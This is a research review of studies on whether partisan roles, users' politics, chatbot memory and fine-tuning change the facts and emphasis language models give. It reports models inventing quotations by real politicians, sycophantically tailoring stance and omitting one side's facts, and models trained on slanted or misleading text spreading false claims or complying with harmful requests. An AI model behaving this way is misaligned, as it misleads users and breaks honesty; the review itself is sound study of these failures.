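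Tam steered the model left and right as it completed 150 sentences about contested issues. The model's stance often changed. It described Medicare for All as a fairer and more effective way to provide health care when steered left, and as a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. In other cases, mainly the style changed. The model called Senator Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" when steered left and said he represented "the radical left" when steered right.

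Factual claims changed too. The leftward version cited the Economic Policy Institute for the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise earnings for about 41 million workers. The rightward version cited the Cato Institute for the claim that it would cost the average family about $1,200 a year. Some completions attributed quotations to real public figures that Tam could not trace to anything they had said. One such quotation had Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, warning that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20 to 30%.

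This fits the idea that partisanship affects which facts a model retrieves or makes up. But Tam chose sentences that either party could plausibly complete, not questions with a known answer, so we can't tell whether steering would change the unemployment rate the model gives for 1988. The steering was also unreliable. When steered to the right, the model wrote that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions, and that adding justices to the Supreme Court would be "a power grab by Trump". Instructing a model to answer as a Republican may also affect it differently from steering its activations.

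A second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared this assistant with the base model Meta built it from. Both completed 84 prompts, and the base model's scores along the partisan direction covered a range more than four times as wide as the assistant's. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. The assistant described the organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

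Tam concludes that Meta's further training left the partisan structure in place but cut the connection between it and the output. The cut can't be complete, because steering along the same direction did change the assistant's writing. Because Tam trained the probe on the assistant, the base model's scores don't reliably show which of its answers lean left or right. Still, the completions suggest that a role prompt may only need to bring back a partisan voice that the base model already had.

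### Truth probes in character

A truth probe works like a party probe, except that researchers train it on true and false statements. They can then put the model in a role and see whether the probe scores a false statement as more true when the character would believe it.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they compared two sets of false statements on similar topics, one the character would have believed and one the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They needed both sets because a role prompt can shift all the scores at once, which would otherwise look like a change of belief.

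When Llama 3.3 70B played a character, the probe gave lower scores to true and false statements alike, but the scores fell least for falsehoods the character would have believed. This happened with all 15 characters. However, the probe still scored those falsehoods close to the ones the character would have rejected, not like true statements.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had Llama state one of the character's false beliefs, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After extra training on 300 in-character answers, Llama stood by the false belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often took the false claim back while staying in character. When a later question depended on the false belief, Llama reasoned from it about a third of the time. With prompting alone, it stood by false beliefs even less often,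 and it stood by most of them only after more intensive training.

That is roughly what we would expect from a performance, but partisan claims could turn out differently. The model has probably seen little opposition to the correct answer about the aether, since hardly anyone still argues for it, whereas millions of people argue about voter fraud and crime. Richard Nixon is the only American politician among the characters, but his results don't help much here because the researchers chose the statements to match his era, not his party.

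In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They first measured how the model represented 9,493 common words. Without a role, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost uncorrelated with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). In the liberal role, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75). In the conservative role, words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (0.79). Seven other models, from Meta and three other developers, showed similar changes.

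The role therefore affects much more than the final choice of words. Kozlowski and colleagues then trained truth probes on the model with no role assigned, using uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, such as the fact that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film. When they gave the model a political role and applied the probes to 360 statements about disputed topics, including election integrity, climate change and COVID-19, the truth ratings were politically slanted.

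The role may have changed what the model treats as true, or the probe may have detected something that usually goes along with truth, such as whether a statement is the right thing for the current speaker to say. Because the researchers sorted the 360 statements by which side would probably endorse them, not by whether they were true, the results also can't show how often a role moved the model away from the facts.

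A probe meant to detect what a model believes can easily detect something else. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues showed this with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, the probe's scores reversed, so it rated wrong answers as true. The probe had probably learned to detect which answer the situation called for, rather than what the model believed.

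Lampinen and colleagues trained a better probe that also worked on opposite day. They then inserted longer conversations in which the model seemed to discuss its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. The probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was taking.

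If a role mainly affects claims that are relevant to it, that would explain why disputed political statements shifted while facts about films and planets did not. Relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the aether was relevant to playing Darwin and the model still treated it as false. The three experiments also used different models, topics and probes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes recent work arguing that models have several directions for truth, some general and some specific to a subject. If that is right, a probe trained on encyclopedia facts may not reliably detect what a model treats as true about an election.

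### Is there a belief behind the role?

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play and not attribute human mental states to it. On this account, a model that plays a Republican and says that crime is rising doesn't believe it. Nor is it lying in the ordinary sense, because it has no different belief to hide. The helpful assistant could also be a role, so the default answer isn't necessarily what the model "really thinks".

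Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan, interpret the results of their Gemma study in this way. They argue that the scores swing because the model is adapting to a role, not because its knowledge has changed. The scores reversed even when the model had not written the conversation, and they reversed again as soon as the role switched back. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model itself appeared to take a position.

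This account is plausible, but it can explain almost any probe result. Sturgeon and colleagues treat a truth score that hardly changes as evidence of role-play, while Lampinen and colleagues treat a score that changes a lot as evidence of role-play too. Both may be right about their own models, but then we can't tell from the score alone whether a partisan persona is only a performance.

The challenge test is more informative for factual questions because it doesn't depend on what a probe measures. A researcher could have a simulated Democrat claim that unemployment rose under Reagan, then challenge the claim and ask a question whose answer depends on it. The researcher should also challenge true statements by the same persona, including some that are awkward for Democrats. Sturgeon's models abandoned about a third of the true statements they had made, so some retractions show only that a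 model gives in to pressure.

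## Do facts change when the user is the partisan?

Chatbots adjust their political answers to the user's politics, but researchers have mostly found changes in stance and emphasis rather than in facts. These changes can be large when the prompt states the user's ideology, but they were small in the most realistic test, an audit of people's own ChatGPT accounts before the 2026 midterm elections. No published study seems to have checked whether a chatbot answers Democrats and Republicans differently when a question has a settled answer, such as whether unemployment fell under Reagan.

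All of this concerns the first route of leakage, in which nobody asks the model to play a part but the user's messages state or suggest their politics. The user might state an identity ("I'm a conservative") or an opinion ("Reagan's tax cuts were a disaster"), or might have asked in an earlier chat for help with a speech to a gun club.

It also matters whether the model changes its facts, its selection of facts, or its tone. A Democrat and a Republican might each ask how the economy did under Reagan. If the model tells the Democrat that unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988, it has changed a fact. If it tells the Democrat about the deep recession of 1982 and the Republican about the fall in unemployment, both answers can be true, and only the selection has changed. If it gives both users the same figures but calls the fall modest to one and impressive to the other, it has changed its tone.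 Selection and tone can both produce slant, a lean towards one party that doesn't require false statements.

### Early work on sycophancy

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of sycophancy in which Sharma and colleagues simply asked models "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to a factual question. The models often abandoned the correct answer. Later researchers found that models agree more readily when users state their view at the start than when they object afterwards, and more readily when users say "I believe" than when they attribute the same belief to somebody else.

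Researchers have known for years that a user can get a model to abandon a correct answer. But in the tests that showed this, the user disputed the particular claim, which is different from mentioning a political party and then asking a neutral question.

Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models tend to give the answer a user prefers, and that training on human ratings can make this worse, according to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). Wei and colleagues found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were more sycophantic on subjective questions. Some of these questions were political and came with a statement that the user was liberal or conservative.

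### When the user states an ideology

Current models still respond strongly to a stated ideology. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote 2,700 short biographies of invented users, varying their ideology, race, gender, age and education. They put each biography before questions about topics such as climate policy, abortion and gun control, adapted from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models answered on a five-point scale.

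All eight models that gave enough usable answers shifted them towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives, which could be at most 4 points, ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. GPT-6 Luna had a gap of 0.68. The other traits had little effect. Among the models that anyone can download, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in answers after adjusting for the other factors, and every other trait accounted for less than 2%.

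A user can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. The researchers worded the same questions in two ways, using, for example, "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the pairs for the downloadable models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Partisan assumptions in the question had a larger effect on average, although some of that may come from the model discussing the assumption itself. Turning off a chatbot's memory doesn't prevent these effects, because the political cues are in the question.

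Some users may not get an answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of them, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore left Gemini out of this analysis.

These results are about stance. A model is being sycophantic if it tells a liberal that the government should do more about climate change and tells a conservative the opposite, but it hasn't necessarily misstated a fact to either of them.

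### Identity or opinion?

In everyday conversation, people often reveal their identity and opinions together, so it is hard to know which one a model is responding to. Fu, Meng and colleagues separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026). They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each item contained facts that helped both sides. One reported that after stricter air quality standards, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%.

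In the baseline condition, the model saw only the news item. In the other conditions, the researchers added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the news, or both. The groups came from a Pew typology with nine categories, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers subtracted the baseline score to find the shift.

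To measure how easily a signal moves a model, they took the difference between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. A model that moves 3 points right for a conservative and 2 points left for a progressive would score 5. Here are three of the models:

| Model | Effect of identity | Effect of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

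Neither the user's identity nor their stated opinions had the larger effect in every model. Identity shifted the answers of all 13 models, but the models that responded most to it tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the user's stated opinion, perhaps because it was arguing with the user. A test that used only opinions would have made Kimi look resistant to sycophancy, even though it was the model most affected by a description of the user.

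When users gave both signals, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the two separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. Even when a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. Those two models apparently gave more weight to what people in that group usually think than to what the user had just said. The judges agreed with each other less in this condition, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

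Fu and colleagues also told five of the models to adopt a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona while commenting for these users. The persona had a large effect on where the answers started. In three of the five models, it explained between 21% and 25% of the variation in scores, more than the user's identity or opinion did. But it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved the answer. A model playing a conservative starts further to the right, but a progressive user can still pull it left about as far as before.

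The judges also marked whether each comment treated one position as the only defensible one, and whether it left out one side's facts or arguments:

| What the model knew about the user | Only one defensible position | One side's facts or arguments left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The last column is the best evidence so far that a user's politics affect which facts a model selects. In the air quality example, a comment that mentioned the 12% rise in costs but not the 22% rise in investment would count as an omission. Telling the model only which group the user belonged to roughly doubled the omission rate.

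However, the models were prompted to give an opinion on the news and told that the analysis was for a user "whose background is provided below". This comes close to an instruction to tailor the answer, which someone asking an ordinary chatbot about unemployment wouldn't give. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because two of the three judges were among the 13 models tested. The judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 responses). None of the judges' categories covered false statements, so they could have missed a comment that misreported the 22% as 2%.

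### What a chatbot picks up from memory

Most people don't write a chatbot a paragraph about their political group. Any information it has about their politics is usually inferred from earlier conversations.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to create this situation with new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. They presented the user as holding views typical of Republicans or Democrats on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. In one version they typed the views into the account's settings, and in the other they tried to get ChatGPT to remember them from conversation.

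For the second version, the researchers first repeated the statements ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing to memory. They then tried discussing each topic with it. After 20 messages against diversity programmes, it was still offering counterarguments and had saved nothing, so they explicitly told it to remember the view.

They then asked eight questions in separate chats. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested border security and church programmes to the user with Republican views in the settings, and investment in renewable energy to the one with Democratic views. It told everyone that voter registration should be necessary, but it mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic profiles and to an account with no stated views. Its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

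This pattern fits responses that select different facts for different profiles rather than change the facts themselves, but the study can't establish that. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu deliberately avoided questions with a single correct answer and didn't fact-check the responses. They also asked most questions only once per profile. When they repeated a question about recent news on another day, the same profile got mostly different stories, so chance could explain some of the other differences.

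Jain and colleagues used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 US college students sent their everyday queries, an average of about 90 each, to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each explain a policy the government could adopt on topics such as immigration, inflation and election integrity, with and without the student's conversation history. The students, who weren't told which explanation was which, rated on a four-point scale how closely each one matched their views.

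When the model could tell the student's politics from the history, the explanations using that history moved closer to the student's views, by roughly a quarter to half a point compared with cases where the model couldn't. The history alone made no clear difference. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the politics at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, reveals little about their politics.

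The form of the memory may also matter. In a separate test about personal conflicts, Jain and colleagues gave models a short profile distilled from each student's chats, with an instruction to personalise. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to tell users they were in the wrong more often than it did without any context, by about 45 percentage points with the profile and 12 points with the full chats. GPT-5.1 showed no clear change with either. Jain and colleagues didn't test the short profiles on political questions.

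### The Princeton audit

The most realistic evidence comes from tests of real accounts just before an election. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts and recorded the answers.

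Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT. It could only use details from earlier conversations, which its memory feature combines even if the user never asked it to remember them.

The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Each participant's account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory. They rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

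The researchers needed the repeats because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. An answer with memory and an answer without it would usually differ a little in slant even if memory had no effect. The difference between two answers with the same setting shows how much variation to expect from chance, which is called the noise floor. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 can be attributed to memory.

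In the audit, the extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was largest for questions about the news. The difference shows that memory changes the slant of answers, but not in which direction.

With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Chance is less of a problem here, because random movements to the left and right tend to cancel out over many users. If the answers for Democrats and Republicans moved equally far, memory would put them about 0.2 standard deviations further apart. The effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the first result (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001).

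ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to the questions about voting, both with memory on. One was probably the answer to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. This user's answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. The average shift was small, but it includes at least one very large one.

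In the other published example, by contrast, a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of medicines received an answer that the judges scored at −1.5 without memory and at 0 with it. Memory moved that answer towards the user's party and also made it more balanced. The researchers summarise their first result as showing that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but they measured a difference between answers, and an answer can differ by being less slanted, as this one did.

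The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. However, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes their finding that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter.

All of these results are preliminary. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy posted *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on 18 November, with the same figures as the original post of 9 November and the same warning that they may change. The audit may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

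For factual beliefs, the main limitation is that the judges rated slant, not accuracy. An answer about tariffs could contain a wrong figure and still score 0, or be entirely correct and score −2. Chatbots do make factual mistakes about elections. CITP cites a Washington Post test from October 2026 in which they sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates. We can't tell from the published results whether Republicans and Democrats get different mistakes.

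### Different facts for different groups

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give different facts to different users. The study asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including climate change, gun control and crime by illegal immigrants. It repeated each request for 100 invented users whose age, sex, education, occupation and other traits reflected the US population.

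To compare two answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with phrases about COVID-19. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (u·v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u·v multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists when we treat them as arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction. The average across all models was 0.8555, with individual models ranging from 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for Grok-4. This average is hard to interpret without a comparison, and it doesn't mean 86% of the facts were the same.

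Banyas and colleagues had each model answer the same user 100 times as a baseline, like the repeated questions at Princeton. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different users were less similar than repeated answers to one user. The researchers also measured what proportion of the organisations and other entities named in either of two answers appeared in both. If one answer cites the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve, and another cites the Census Bureau and Zillow, they share one of three names. On this measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across users. The researchers conclude that the user's identity mostly affects emphasis, and that the set of names the models mention is more stable.

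The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the repeated answers covered only one user and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. Answers vary more on some topics than on others, whoever is asking. Average similarity was 0.92 for requests for statistics on the trade deficit and 0.82 for a question about how housing costs are changing. The comparison therefore partly mixes differences between users with differences between topics.

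The study also compares demographic groups rather than Democrats and Republicans. When asked whether the border with Mexico is secure, Qwen3-Max began with facts about enforcement for one group of users and with geography, such as the border's length, for another. Banyas and colleagues suggest that the model was associating age and sex with views on border control. But the geography group's average age was 21 and the enforcement group's was 39, so the model may just have been simplifying for younger readers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simplified its answer to the same question for users under 21, comparing border documents to a library card.

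The researchers also didn't check whether any of the facts were true. "Unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell" are similar sentences about the same subject, so a score based on overall meaning could easily miss that they contradict each other.

### Changed facts and changed emphasis

Outside politics, some evidence suggests that a user's history can make a model get a fact wrong. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count an error as caused by personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. In one simulation, small models played students and asked larger models about facts they didn't know. When the larger model could see a user's history, the students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average. The questions were general knowledge and the models were fairly small, so this doesn't show that today's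 chatbots give Republicans and Democrats different unemployment figures.

There is much better evidence that models change their emphasis for political users than that they change the facts. This is partly because researchers asked for opinions, policy suggestions and open-ended accounts, then scored the answers for stance, slant or similarity. These methods could detect a change of emphasis but would mostly have missed a false number, so the lack of evidence for partisan errors is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

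Still, there is some reason to expect a model's emphasis to change more easily than the facts it states. A model asked "How have the tariffs affected the country?" has to choose among many true answers, while "What was the unemployment rate in 1988?" has only one. The highly similar answers about the trade deficit are consistent with this, as are the nearly identical answers about the effects of climate change.

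A change of emphasis can still affect what users believe about the facts. A Democrat who asks about the Reagan economy and reads only about the 1982 recession may reasonably conclude that unemployment was higher in 1988 than in 1980. That user would then give the wrong answer in a survey, even though the chatbot had said nothing false.

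## Do partisan answers persist after the role ends or through training?

Training seems to spread partisan answers much further than an earlier role in the same conversation does. Training GPT-4.1 on two hundred slanted answers about economics shifted its answers on criminal justice and the environment, and training another model on a hundred misleading passages about bushfires changed its account of a real event. The evidence on roles that have ended is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have asked a model a factual question after it stopped playing a Democrat or a Republican. Carryover is also hard to measure because the usual baseline is the model's default answer, which often already resembles the Democratic one.

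### What an earlier role leaves in the conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Democratic activist's speech about the Reagan years, then asks whether unemployment fell between 1980 and 1988. The model still receives the speech along with the new question.

If the speech includes a claim that unemployment rose, the model may simply repeat it. Even without such a claim, the model may continue in the voice of the kind of speaker the speech suggests. Its training as an assistant makes this less likely, and so does the question, which reads like a request for information rather than for more of the speech.

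Earlier text can lead a model to adopt a role without being told to. Sturgeon and colleagues began their test with up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a historical figure's life, without naming the figure or asking the model to play anyone. The more of these the model received, the more it answered as that person. With 32, the truth probe favoured the figure's false beliefs over comparable falsehoods about half as strongly as with a full role prompt.

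Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran the closest test with partisan text, reported in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They showed GPT-4.1 five left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions, then asked it new questions. Its answers on economics moved most of the way to those of a version trained on 200 such answers. Its answers on other subjects moved much less, especially after the right-leaning examples. The pattern was similar when the examples appeared as earlier turns in the conversation.

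So a speech about Reagan's economy would probably affect a later answer about unemployment more than one about climate. But in the main version of this test, the prompt also told the model to respond as it had in the examples, so the role hadn't really ended. And the researchers measured political lean rather than accuracy.

### Drift and recovery

Researchers have studied more generally how models move away from the assistant character. Chen and colleagues (2025) described "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters in general. They recorded three models' activations in 275 roles and as the ordinary assistant, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant.

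Simulated users then talked to the models for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved them away, and asking for a partisan speech is a request of this kind. But the drift didn't build up much by itself. The latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end.

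In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied with the request (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). At about the same distance, a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel. Similarly, a simulated Democrat and a simulated Republican might be equally far from the assistant but give different unemployment figures. The role was in the system prompt, which normally applies to the whole conversation, so the model was probably still in character when it received the harmful request.

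In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault dropped Paul's persona after the start of each session but kept the conversation history. When that history contained an exchange with a person that strongly showed Paul's character, the model treated Paul as somebody else in none of 20 tests. After a single automated status check, it did so in 8 of 10. A conversation can therefore sustain a role without the original instruction, but one message of a different kind may be enough to end it.

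Roles can also fade while the model is still instructed to play them. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares answers with and without a persona over long dialogues, some lasting more than 100 rounds. By the final round, the patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers had become 41% less common.

None of these studies tests partisan facts, but they suggest that a plain question such as "What was the unemployment rate in 1988?" would usually bring a model most of the way back to its default answer. A question phrased to match the speech, such as "So how bad did unemployment get?", might not.

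### How narrow training spreads

A model fine-tuned on right-leaning answers about economics can learn something specific to economics, or it can become more like the kind of author who would write those answers. In the second case, its answers on crime and climate will change too, because it learned from its original training text that people who favour low taxes also tend to have particular views on those subjects.

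Graham and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on answers to the same 200 economics questions. One set of answers leaned right, one leaned left and one was meant to be balanced. All were in dry academic prose and factually defensible. They also made smaller sets that resembled what a business might use. An AI judge then scored answers on ten other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the researchers subtracted the original model's scores:

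| Training data | Examples | Average shift (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity and inclusion | 50 | +0.15 |

Multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

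Most of these results concern opinions, but the models also made some false claims. Asked a leading question about the writer Charles Murray, one right-leaning version claimed that genetic differences explain 70–80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. The evidence doesn't support this, and the original model dismissed the idea.

In a separate, more systematic experiment on health, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the tone of a wellness magazine. Its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and to 0.10 when the training answers were false. So style alone can make a model correct fewer false beliefs, even when the training text is accurate.

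Training a model on a preference associated with one political side doesn't always shift its political answers toward that side. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained to prefer coastal teams and the other southern ones. Neither became clearly more liberal or conservative on nine political questions. Some answers changed, occasionally to radical positions, but the models often couldn't justify the new answers coherently. Team preference may be too weakly related to a writer's politics, or the model may not have learned the connection.

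How far a trained behaviour spreads may be fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and tested them on others. Their results approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of answers that show the behaviour on the training subject, and q is the share on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe advice 84% of the time on the training subject would give it about 62% of the time on the other. If weaker training reduced the first figure to 50%, the second would be about 31%.

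Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so when the behaviour spread less, it was only because the models had learned less of it. For sycophancy, q was about equal to p, meaning that a model that had learned to flatter users about the law flattered them about as often on finance and sport. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train any partisan personas, so we don't know whether partisanship spreads as easily.

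### When training changes factual claims

The clearest evidence that politically charged text can change a model's factual answers involves a false claim about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Of the 183 people who had faced legal action in New South Wales, police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up under 2% of the training text. For comparison, they trained it on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text instead. They repeated each training run three times and asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires:

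| Training text | Answers claiming arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false claims. The models had no assigned role and no information about the user. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three runs on misleading posts produced 5, 2 and 8 false claims.

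Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the model the story, Tian and Rizoiu varied them separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated the false claim about arrests. When the passages gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly, 42% of answers repeated 183, but none repeated the claim about arrests. Partisan writers often put a slanted description next to a correct figure, so checking only the figures in a training set could miss much of the problem.

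Asking a model directly for a fact can also miss the effects of earlier training. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capital cities and then retrained it on the true ones. It favoured the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in a game where its yes-or-no answers had to identify the capital among eight cities, it succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 88% for a model that had never seen the false statements. The model was small, and the result depended on how the researchers introduced the falsehoods. Still, it suggests that one correct answer about unemployment would not prove that partisan training had no effect.

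Training a model on one subject can also make it maintain false claims about unrelated ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to give bad medical advice, then had it state falsehoods in 13 categories, including denials of historical atrocities. When challenged, it maintained 56% of them, while the original model retracted nearly all of them. It maintained only 35% of true statements, so the training hadn't just made it less likely to retract statements in general. But the researchers supplied the false claims, so we can't tell how often the model would have made them unprompted.

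Nobody seems to have trained a recent model on one party's survey answers and then tested its general factual accuracy. When Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on human Democrats' and Republicans' estimates, the partisan gap carried over to held-out questions, but those questions closely resembled the training ones.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to imitate the answers of the American public as a whole. Training on 70% of a set of about 1,500 opinion questions lowered its scores on almost all of the 15 general-knowledge subjects shown. Jo suggests that learning to spread its answers across lettered choices, which both the survey and the knowledge test used, may have confused the model. The drop therefore may not mean that imitating public opinion makes a model less accurate. Training on answers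 from the game show *Family Feud*, which aren't multiple choice, improved the scores.

### Whose answers does the default resemble?

If an assistant's default answer already matches its answer as a Democrat, playing a Democrat will seem to change nothing, while playing a Republican will seem to change a lot. Two studies from 2024 found roughly this pattern for political values. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, asked GPT-4o to rate six Republican and six Democratic value statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings:

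| GPT-4o's assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |

The default ratings were within about 1 point of the simulated Democrat's and 2.4 to 3 points from the simulated Republican's. Telling the model it was a political independent made little difference. The party prompts also described each side's view of government, and they shifted the ratings much less without that description. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, also found that ChatGPT's default answers leaned Democratic and that a Republican persona could bring them close to neutral.

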